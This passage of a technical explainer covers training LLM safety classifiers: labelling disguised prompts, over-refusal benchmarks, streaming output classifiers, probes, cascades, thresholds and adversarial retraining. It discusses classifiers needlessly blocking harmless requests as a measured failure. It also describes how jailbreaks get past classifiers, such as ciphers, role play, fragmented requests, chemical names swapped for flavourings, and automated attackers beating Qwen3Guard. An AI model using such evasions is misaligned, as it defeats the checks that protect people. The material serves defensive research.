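These errors are worse than random noise. Suppose a developer disguises 1,000 harmful requests, 80 lose their harmful aim, and all 1,000 keep the original label. The training set now has 80 disguised harmless prompts marked as harmful, which train the classifier to treat disguise as harm. Correctly labelled disguised harmless prompts are included to prevent this. A harmful prompt can also end up labelled harmless, if a tactic adds a dangerous goal to a harmless request.

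Output and exchange classifiers also need labels for answers. A harmful prompt doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the main model may refuse, or it may agree and then write something useless. For much of their data, Rao and colleagues asked language models to write both a refusal and a compliant answer to each prompt. Models don't always follow such instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4 label the answers and re-sorted any that didn't match the intended type.

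They also labelled refusal separately from harm. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so they would get the same harm label. An early version of their classifier often misjudged answers that complied but included warnings or caveats, and they generated more of these for training.

Useless answers call for a finer scale. To evaluate attacks, Qi and colleagues use a score from the StrongREJECT benchmark:

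harmfulness = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer that agrees to help but gets the lowest rating on both measures receives a score of 0, the same as a refusal. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness receives 0.5, and a developer who wanted a yes-or-no training label would still have to choose a cutoff score.

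The model that assigns the labels can also fail. Young found that some guardrails answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. A labelling program therefore needs a rule for outputs that contain no verdict. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which uses WildGuard to detect refusals, recorded such failures explicitly when building its training data. During evaluation, however, it counted any output without the expected phrase as a non-refusal and kept no separate record. The second policy would be risky for making training labels, because a prompt that stopped the model from giving a verdict would still get a definite label.

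WildGuard's own training set may contain errors of this sort. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the set's 1,888 prompts from real chatbot users, and Rao and colleagues did not think these needed an audit. But in their tests the same tool scored an F1 of only 6.8 out of 100 on disguised prompts, which almost certainly means it missed nearly all the harmful ones. Some jailbreaks from real users could therefore be labelled harmless in the training data. The damage is probably small, since these prompts make up about 2% of the training set.

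Some requests have no agreed label. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives a request to diagnose the user's symptoms as an example of its plain harmful category, though many people would call that an ordinary health question. *GLiGuard* points out similar problems in a benchmark that marks "wipe out the competition" and a request for Frodo Baggins's personal data as harmful. Phishing requests, which Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier permits, would be harmful under most general policies. In such cases the label records a policy decision, so a developer who uses someone else's dataset also adopts their policy.

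### Checking the labels

An intent-preservation test checks whether a disguised prompt still makes the same request as its seed. *WildTeaming at Scale* uses two small classifiers, one to remove attacks that have drifted off topic and one to remove attacks that no longer carry much risk. Qi and colleagues use a language model, Gemma 4, to check both harmful and harmless prompts. They drop a disguised harmful prompt if the task has changed or become vague, and a disguised harmless prompt if it has become a real unsafe request. Each surviving prompt takes its label from its seed request, not from the current classifier's predictions, because training on those would teach the classifier to repeat its mistakes.

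Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the disguised prompts in their attack results kept their original intent, and instructed it to ignore any text meant to influence its judgement. They then repeated the judging with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across seven attack methods, two guardrails and two benchmarks, no attack success rate changed by more than 1.3 percentage points. This supports the overall rates, but two judges can produce the same rate while disagreeing about individual prompts, and two language models may be misled by the same disguise. The comparison also left out Gemma, which filtered the training data.

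Human audits can catch errors that models share. Rao and colleagues had people label 500 items and compared the majority vote with GPT-4's labels. The two agreed on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and only 82% for harm in the answer. If the 92% rate also held for the roughly 31,500 synthetic disguised prompts in the training set, the annotators would reject about 2,500 of their labels. The true number could be higher, since disguised prompts are harder to judge than plain ones and the published rates don't separate the two.

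People disagree with each other as well. For WildGuard's test set, three annotators labelled each item, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm in the answer. If half the prompts are harmful, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agree on about 78% of prompts. Rao and colleagues took the majority vote, removed items on which no two annotators agreed, and inspected items where GPT-4's label differed from the vote. These steps make the test labels more reliable, but removing the items that people found hardest to judge may also make the test easier than real traffic.

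### What harmless examples did for DARWIN-Guard

The July 2026 paper on DARWIN-Guard tests how much harmless examples help in training a guardrail classifier itself. Qi and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and trained it for 20 rounds of 500 prompts each. Each round had 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the plain versions of all 250, so nine out of ten training examples were harmless.

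They then trained one version without disguising the harmless prompts and another without any harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmless test prompts that each version let through. PIQA contains everyday questions about how physical objects work, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests meant to provoke needless refusals.

| Training data | PIQA passed | JBB-Benign passed |
|---|---|---|
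| Full | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Recall on unsafe prompts rose as harmless examples were removed. Qi and colleagues suggest this may reflect "conservative filtering" rather than better recognition of intent. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall but be useless. The size of the increase in false positives supports their explanation. The false-positive rate on PIQA rose from 1.2% to 41.8%, while average recall across nine benchmarks could rise by at most five points, since the full version already averaged 95.0%.

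If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the other 990 resembled PIQA prompts, five more points of recall would catch one extra harmful request in every 2,000 requests, while the higher false-positive rate would block about 800 more harmless ones. A developer could probably get a similar rise in recall, and block far fewer extra harmless requests, by lowering the full version's threshold.

The middle row is harder to explain. The test prompts were all undisguised, so a classifier that had only learned to flag disguises should not have flagged them. The classifier may have learned a broader shortcut. Each PIQA prompt combined a question with its answer choices, and this layout may have resembled a template closely enough for the classifier to flag it. Or the classifier may have become more likely to flag any prompt. If Qi and colleagues did not replace the disguised harmless prompts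 with other harmless examples, the ablation also left fewer harmless examples in training, and the effect of that can't be separated from the effect of removing the disguised ones. Testing all three versions on disguised harmless prompts would have helped.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Ordinary questions are a weak test of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), the defences Self-Reminder and RPO refused fewer than 1% of questions on standard science, mathematics and coding benchmarks. On XSTest, which uses harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points over the undefended model.

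XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt uses an alarming word in a harmless sense. *CourtGuard* (2026), which examines how labels change under different safety policies, predicts few changes here because XSTest's writers chose clear cases. The remaining disputes are over safe but sensitive requests, for example whether a detail about someone is public or private.

Current guardrails do well on it. DARWIN-Guard passes 97.6% of the safe prompts, and YuFeng-XGuard, the strongest rival in that comparison, passes 94.0%. Arbiter, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 4.8%, and a newer design in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags fewer. The top classifiers differ by only a few prompts, since there are 250 in total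 and DARWIN-Guard wrongly flags six of them and Arbiter twelve. Scores are lower on JBB-Benign, at 80.0% for DARWIN-Guard and 59.0% for YuFeng-XGuard.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats a strong XSTest score as a sign that a classifier relies less on keywords and more on context. That is reasonable only if the score covers both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model that never refused anything would score perfectly on the safe ones. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports no refusals on the safe prompts and calls this exceptional calibration, but its model handled only 58.6% of the unsafe prompts correctly.

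OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same type, has this problem too. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, while two other guardrails, GradSafe and JBShield, rejected two and none, respectively. Llama Guard also stopped more attacks, so the others' lower rejection counts don't show that they are better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. OR-Bench would not be an independent test for DARWIN-Guard, because Qi and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from it.

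The alarming words are different for classifiers that detect manipulation. Li and Liu use the term over-defence for flagging a harmless sentence because it contains a word common in injection attacks, such as "ignore". They found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then removed irrelevant ones with the help of a language model and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words. Several classifiers available in 2024 scored poorly on the resulting test, NotInject.

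| Classifier | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | NotInject sentences passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

Li and Liu's ablations link the problem directly to attack data. Their first version of InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard, caught 70.2% of attacks and passed 75.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. They then added 435 generated attacks in formats that were rare in the training data, such as spreadsheets and log files. These made up less than 3% of the attacks in the training set. The retrained classifier caught 76.0% of attacks and passed a larger share of ordinary harmless prompts, but it passed only 64.3% of NotInject.

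To repair the damage, Li and Liu ran the classifier on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then passed 87.3% of NotInject and caught 77.4% of attacks, slightly more than before the repair. Further training of the existing classifier on the new sentences raised the NotInject score only to 68.1%, so the bias was hard to remove once learned. The 87.3% figure may overstate how well the method works, because the same model wrote the repair sentences and the test sentences in much the same way.

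XSTest, OR-Bench and NotInject mostly measure how a classifier handles plain harmless requests with suspicious words or topics, so they can fail to detect a classifier that has learned to treat disguise itself as harm. In the Llama 2 experiment, the model trained only on disguised harmful prompts refused 7.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly fewer than the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all four kinds of prompt. But it also refused 54.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the other model.

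## Training the input and output classifiers and setting the threshold

Once a developer has labelled prompts and answers, the developer can train the classifiers on them and set the thresholds. An output classifier is harder to train than an input classifier because it has to score an answer while the main model is still writing it.

### Teaching a language model to predict a label

Most recent guardrail classifiers start out as language models, which are already good at predicting the next token. The developer uses this ability by putting the user's prompt in a template that describes what to block and ends just before the verdict. The template that Sharma and colleagues use for chemical weapons ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, which the model completes with its next word.

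The model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely token. A simple score compares the logits of the two label words:

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Here u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". If u is 2 and s is 3, the score is about 0.27. The cross-entropy loss, which penalizes wrong scores, is −ln(score) for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31 on a harmful prompt and 0.31 on a harmless one, while a score of 0.02 on a harmful prompt gives a loss of 3.91. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

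Adjusting all the parameters of a large classifier takes a lot of compute, but a developer can improve it substantially by training very few. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LlamaGuard with a method called LoRA to build *DecipherGuard*, another guardrail from the AdaptiveGuard researchers. LoRA freezes each of the model's large weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices, training only the thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their settings mean training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. They computed the loss only on the label, so training did not penalize the model for failing to predict the prompt. Training on 940 jailbreak prompts took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

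Sharma and colleagues got the best classifiers by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Starting from a safety-trained assistant gave worse results, probably because its earlier training already affects what it classifies as harmful. For example, it may treat all talk of explosives as harmful when this classifier should block only text about chemical weapons.

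### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

An output classifier must produce a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues do this by adding a value head, a small layer that converts the classifier's internal state at each token into a number between 0 and 1. In their tests, predicting a label word worked better than a value head for both input and output classifiers. They still chose the value head for the output classifier because it makes streaming simpler, and the loss in accuracy was smaller than for the input classifier.

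The loss for an answer of T tokens has two parts:

total loss = λ × L_text + (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the answer. It acts as a regulariser, which discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight. Each of the other terms is the cross-entropy loss on one prefix, which is the answer up to a given token. Every prefix takes the label of the whole answer, so a harmful answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 prefixes labelled harmful.

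The table shows the cross-entropy terms for an invented four-token harmful answer under two versions of the loss. One uses each prefix's own score, and the other uses the highest score so far, called the cumulative maximum.

| Prefix | Own score | Loss | Highest score so far | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 2 tokens | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 3 tokens | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
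| 4 tokens | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 6.62 | | 4.68 |

The cumulative maximum is closer to how the classifier is used. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would stop this answer at the second token, so the low score at the third token would have no effect. The loss based on each prefix's own score is still 2.30 at that token.

Now suppose the answer is harmless and the scores are 0.02, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. When each prefix uses its own score, the spike to 0.70 adds 1.20 to the loss, and the total is 1.38. With the cumulative maximum, the second token and both later tokens each add 1.20, for a total of 3.63. In an answer of several hundred tokens, one early spike could add hundreds to the loss.

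This severity makes sense because a single score above the threshold ends the answer, and a long answer has many tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Answers in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 607 tokens. If false alarms at different tokens were independent, limiting them to 0.05% of answers would allow only about one per 1.2 million tokens. In practice, neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the real requirement is looser but still strict.

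With the cumulative maximum, only the highest score so far affects the loss. In the harmful example, training gets no signal to correct the 0.10, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with each prefix's own score and gradually shift to the cumulative maximum over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through that shift, the third prefix would count as 0.40, the average of 0.10 and 0.70.

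### Where the harm begins

More than half of the 6.62 comes from the first token, which could be a harmless word such as "To". Labelling every prefix with the label of the whole answer trains the classifier to flag harm before any has appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains the problem with two answers that share a harmless opening, but only one of which turns harmful. The loss pushes the score for the shared opening up in one case and down in the other, so the score settles at 0.5. That score is a fair prediction of whether the full answer will be harmful, but it overstates the harm in what the user has read so far.

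Researchers have tried other ways to label a prefix. *Kelp* (2025) describes a loss that pushes the first few scores of every answer towards harmless and the last few towards the answer's own label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses labels that switch to harmful at the token where the harm starts, in a training set of 584,575 English answers. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) questions whether such a point reliably exists, since harm often comes from a combination of phrases and depends on context.

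Token-level labels also don't guarantee that a classifier reacts to the harm itself. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers. Two streaming classifiers trained on token-level labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop the answers before that token, often near the beginning. *NExT-Guard* suggests that they were reacting to keywords. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the paper proposes a rival method and the harm in the 300 answers was easy to locate.

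A classifier that stops a harmful answer early may only have learned what the openings of harmful answers look like. It would then also block harmless answers with similar openings, and it could miss harmful answers with unfamiliar ones. In a test made up of complete answers with one label each, the early stop still counts as a success.

Stopping too late is the opposite risk. Sharma and colleagues checked for it with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier caught, they kept only the visible text, up to the token where the score crossed the threshold, and asked a language model whether that text was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases. Counting those as failures lowers the share of answers successfully blocked to about 95.5%, so late stopping was a small problem in that test.

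### Answers written under attack

A jailbreak usually changes the answer as well as the prompt. A model that has accepted a role may answer in character, and one that has followed an unusual formatting instruction may produce text unlike its normal prose. An output classifier takes only the answer as input, so disguised prompts help train it only if the training set also includes the answers to them.

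Many public datasets contain only prompts, so developers have to generate the answers. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guardrails from Alibaba, used several ordinary language models along with versions whose safety training had been removed. Removing safety training is an efficient way to get harmful answers, but a model that complies with a plain request tends to answer in clear, well-organised prose. An answer that an attacker gets by disguising the request may be vague, broken up or in another language, and a classifier trained only on clear answers could miss it.

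Some attacks make the model's outputs easier for the output classifier to detect. Sharma and colleagues suspect that several jailbreaks in their tests damaged the model's ability to write sensible answers, and that the classifier was more likely to flag the strange results. An attack that leaves the prose intact wouldn't have this effect.

The training set also needs harmless answers in the same strange formats, for the same reason it needs harmless disguised prompts. It needs helpful harmless answers too, so the classifier doesn't rely on refusal language to recognize a safe answer. *YuFeng-XGuard* collected evasive answers and had language models rewrite them as useful, harmless ones.

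### Reading the answer beside its prompt

Some harmful answers look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who told the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with those of harmless substances, such as food flavourings, so that the answer read like a recipe. More training on answers alone would not solve this, because the same text could be a real recipe, and only the prompt shows which it is.

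The input classifier can't always detect a harmful request. Attackers also split a request into pieces, scattered them through a long harmless text and asked the model to put them together. The pieces look harmless in context, and the request becomes visible only when the model starts to reassemble it.

These disguises reduce the main model's capability by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

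Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone and then scores the whole conversation, including the prompt, as each batch of new tokens arrives. The system stores its computation on the prompt and reuses it each time, which keeps the total compute manageable.

Anthropic used its standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training. This probably worked because the template already covers every turn of a dialogue, including unfinished answers.

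In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the older pair of classifiers. Some of the improvement could have come from its larger size, because it was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older output classifier was a small internal model. The exchange classifier also made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

### Cascades and probes

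Anthropic reduced the compute required by using a cascade. When the first stage, which uses little compute, flags an exchange, the system runs a second check instead of refusing. The developer can therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept many false alarms. However, a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%.

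The first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a first stage about one-third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. It reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements had already reduced compute by a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic, and Anthropic later replaced it with a probe.

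A probe adds little computation because it reuses the internal activity that the main model has already computed to write the answer. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the paper's example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

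The probes in *False Sense of Security*, described earlier, mostly learned wording, so a probe needs careful training. Anthropic made two changes to the usual method. The first was averaging the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that one token would score 0.9997 by itself, but the average logit of −3.25 gives a score of 0.04. A single high-scoring token therefore doesn't block the answer, but several suspicious tokens in a row still can. When the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

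The other change was a weighted loss that deals with the problem of harmless openings. Each prefix gets a weight that rises steeply with its score:

weight of prefix t = e^(zₜ/τ) / sum of e^(z/τ) over all prefixes

Here z is the averaged logit, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic set τ to 1. The table applies this weighting to the two invented answers from before, without the 16-token averaging.

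| Answer | Scores | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.02, 0.70, 0.10, 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| Harmless, with a spike | 0.02, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.12 |

In the harmful answer, the first token now has a weight of about 0.001, so scoring an innocent opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In the harmless answer, the spike receives 93% of the weight and the loss triples. This suits a streaming system, which has to detect a harmful answer at some point but must never raise a false alarm. Combining averaging and weighting worked better than either alone. The weighted loss also worked better than the cumulative maximum.

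Anthropic trained the probe on soft labels, which are scores from a larger classifier. A borderline exchange might have a label of 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. A small model can learn from soft labels which cases are doubtful, but here ordinary labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data, although their methods may have resembled some in it. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

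Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either one alone. They tended to make different mistakes, while two separate classifiers made more similar ones. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used to measure the result, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair.

The final system has the probe as its first stage and the Haiku classifier as its second. For exchanges that reach the second stage, it combines the two logits:

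final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is −0.8 and the score is 0.31. The probe alone would have given a score of 0.73, so including the classifier changes the likely outcome from a block to a pass.

### Which system the published figures describe

The two abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* report figures for different systems, according to a table in the January 2026 preprint. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports that costs fell by a factor of 5.4 and that 0.036% of production traffic was refused. The preprint's abstract reports a factor of 40 and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

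| System | Cost relative to the older pair of classifiers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Dividing 150 by 27.8 gives 5.4, so the conference abstract describes the two-classifier cascade. Dividing 150 by 3.5 gives about 43, which fits the preprint's rounded figure of 40 for the version with a probe. The conference abstract presents probes as a separate exploration, and Anthropic seems to have built them into a full system later.

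The later system uses much less compute but had a slightly higher refusal rate. The difference may not mean much, because Anthropic measured the two systems at different times and on traffic to different Claude models. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it.

When Anthropic rebuilt the first-generation design for the later study, the rebuilt version had a refusal rate of 0.073%. A fair comparison is between that rate and 0.05%, a reduction of about a third. The preprint also compares 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first generation, an almost eightfold difference, but the 0.38% came from classifiers with a different policy and different thresholds. The refusal rate had already fallen much further during the first project, from about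 44% of traffic in the system that outside attackers tested.

The compute figures also can't be compared directly, because the older 23.7% is a share of the compute used to run the main model, whereas 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older classifiers. If those classifiers still added about 23.7% to the main model's compute, the newest system would add less than 1%.

### Decoding the prompt first

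A developer can also try to undo a disguise before running the classifier. Yang and colleagues put a decoding step in front of LlamaGuard to handle three disguises. It reverses one common text encoding, translates Zulu into English, and tries every shift of a simple letter-substitution cipher until the result looks like English. LlamaGuard then classifies the plain text. The decoding adds about 38 milliseconds to a check that takes 333.

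They tested decoding and fine-tuning separately and together on ten types of jailbreak. They didn't publish false-positive rates for each version, so the rates in the last column are calculated from their published combined measure.

| Version | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 57.7% | about 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | about 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | about 0.9% |
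| With both | 94.1% | about 1.1% |

Decoding caught many more attacks without any new training data and with almost no change in false positives. Fine-tuning caught even more but flagged several times as many harmless prompts, perhaps because the training data, as described, included only jailbreak prompts labeled "unsafe". The harmless test prompts were ordinary, undisguised instructions, so the false-positive rate on disguised harmless prompts could be much higher.

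Decoding added less than two points once LlamaGuard had been trained on the attacks, but the same ten types of attack appeared in training and testing. Decoding should help more when a developer has no examples of an encoding to train on but knows how to reverse it.

Decoding a prompt before classifying it works only for encodings the decoder has been programmed to undo. It doesn't help against role play, and a new cipher or several layers of encoding could defeat it. When decoding works, the classifier receives the actual request, so it should block harmful encoded questions and let harmless ones through. Training the classifier on encoded examples can't guarantee that it will make this distinction.

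### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This could help with unfamiliar disguises, since a model might work out the purpose of a prompt even if it has never seen one like it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps when false alarms have to be rare. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety examples and ran it with and without the reasoning step.

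Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at the default threshold the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of harmless items on average. With the threshold raised until no more than 1% of harmless items were flagged, the reasoning version caught 13.8% of harmful ones, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%.

This probably happens because reasoning makes the model overconfident. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold can separate mistakes from correct verdicts only if the mistakes get lower scores. When both score 99%, raising the threshold enough to pass the harmless prompt also lets attacks through.

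Mislabelled test items may have lowered both results, because even a few harmful items labelled as harmless would force the threshold up. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the two versions, since both were tested with the same labels. The study used small models and averaged results across plain and disguised prompts, so it provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps with new attack families. Averaging the two versions' scores kept most of the benefits of each.

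The *YuFeng-XGuard* model gives its verdict in its first token, and that token's probability serves as the score. An explanation comes after the verdict, and only if the operator wants one, so it can help a person review the decision but can't have influenced it. Any benefit from reasoning has to come through training, which used 2.8 million examples with explanations written by larger models.

Reasoning is also slow. In cost estimates by Sharma and colleagues, a reasoning classifier wrote about 250 tokens to judge an answer that averaged 607. *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade that scores every token with little compute and sends only flagged content to a reasoning guardrail. This seems like the best place to use reasoning. If the first stage flags 5.5% of harmless traffic and the reasoning stage wrongly flags 1% of that, the overall false-positive rate is 0.055%. But the harmless exchanges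 that reach the second stage are the most suspicious-looking ones, so 1% may be hard to achieve.

### Setting the threshold

Very low false-positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-positive rates, using the refusal figures from Anthropic's two studies.

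| | 0.38% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 16.0% |

Precision is 95 / 3,895 in the first case and 95 / 595 in the second. Even with the better classifier, five out of six blocks are mistakes. If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would have a precision of about 66%. Precision therefore depends heavily on who uses the service, and precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is almost useless for predicting precision in deployment.

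The example assumes that both classifiers catch 95% of attacks. If a developer moved one classifier's threshold to get from 0.38% to 0.05%, that classifier would catch fewer.

To choose a threshold, a developer runs the classifier on ordinary traffic and finds the score that only a small share of exchanges exceed. Anthropic set the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Comparing classifiers at the same flag rate is fairer than comparing them at a score of 0.5, because that score can flag different shares of traffic for different models.

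Estimating the flag rate precisely takes a lot of traffic. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a flag rate of 0.1% means ten flags, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Some of the flagged conversations may be harmful, so the flag rate isn't exactly the false-positive rate. In the invented example, 95 correct blocks would be a noticeable part of the total at a flag rate of 0.05%.

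A developer using two classifiers has to set their thresholds together. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, add at most five points on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, and flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts. They chose the thresholds using the same jailbreak dataset on which they later reported results, which could slightly inflate those results. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only two numbers on thousands of prompts.

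Streaming classifiers have other settings besides the threshold. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer only after a chosen number of tokens have been flagged as harmful. A higher number causes fewer false alarms but lets more of a harmful answer reach the user. *PGuard* allows a separate threshold for each category of harm, so a developer could accept more false alarms about weapons than about insults.

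A threshold that adds few refusals on average can still block some users, such as working chemists, far more often. The classifiers that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble understanding advanced chemistry.

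## Retraining against an attacker that adapts

Once a developer deploys a classifier, its weights and threshold stay fixed while attackers keep changing their prompts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, when they are submitted as written. Qi and colleagues gave their automated attacker up to 60 tries at each request and let it see the classifier's verdict after every try. It got 99.7% of the requests past Qwen3Guard, in fewer than three tries on average.

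Developers can respond with adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier on the attacks that get past it and then attacking it again. Dinan and colleagues did this with crowdworkers as the attackers.

### A moving target

Adversarial training has two sides. The attacker searches for a disguise that keeps a request's true label but makes the current classifier get it wrong. Training then adjusts the classifier to get that disguise right. Written as one problem, the goal is to find the classifier with the lowest value of:

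average over requests of [highest loss over all label-preserving disguises]

The attacker handles the part in brackets, and training handles the rest. The loss is still cross-entropy. The formula also covers harmless requests, since the attacker can look for a disguise that gets one blocked.

The table shows invented scores for one harmful request in three disguises, before and after the developer retrains the classifier on disguise C.

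| Disguise | Score before | Loss before | Score after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Retraining fixed C but made B worse, so an adaptive attacker would switch to B. A developer who trains once on a fixed attack set wouldn't notice, because that set reflects the weaknesses of whatever classifier existed when someone collected it.

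No attacker can check every disguise, so the "highest loss" is only the highest the attacker found. A low loss during training could mean the classifier is strong or the attacker is weak.

### The loop behind DARWIN-Guard

Qi and colleagues train DARWIN-Guard in rounds, each starting from the previous round's classifier:

1. The attacker takes a batch of plain requests, some harmful and some harmless.
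2. It disguises each request and submits the result to the current classifier. It stops at the first wrong verdict, or after 20 attempts, in which case it keeps the last version.
3. A language model removes disguised prompts that no longer make the original request.
4. The classifier trains once through the remaining disguised prompts and their plain versions.

Stopping at the first mistake saves computation, but the attacker then finds a disguise that works, not necessarily the one with the highest loss. The loop therefore only roughly implements the formula above.

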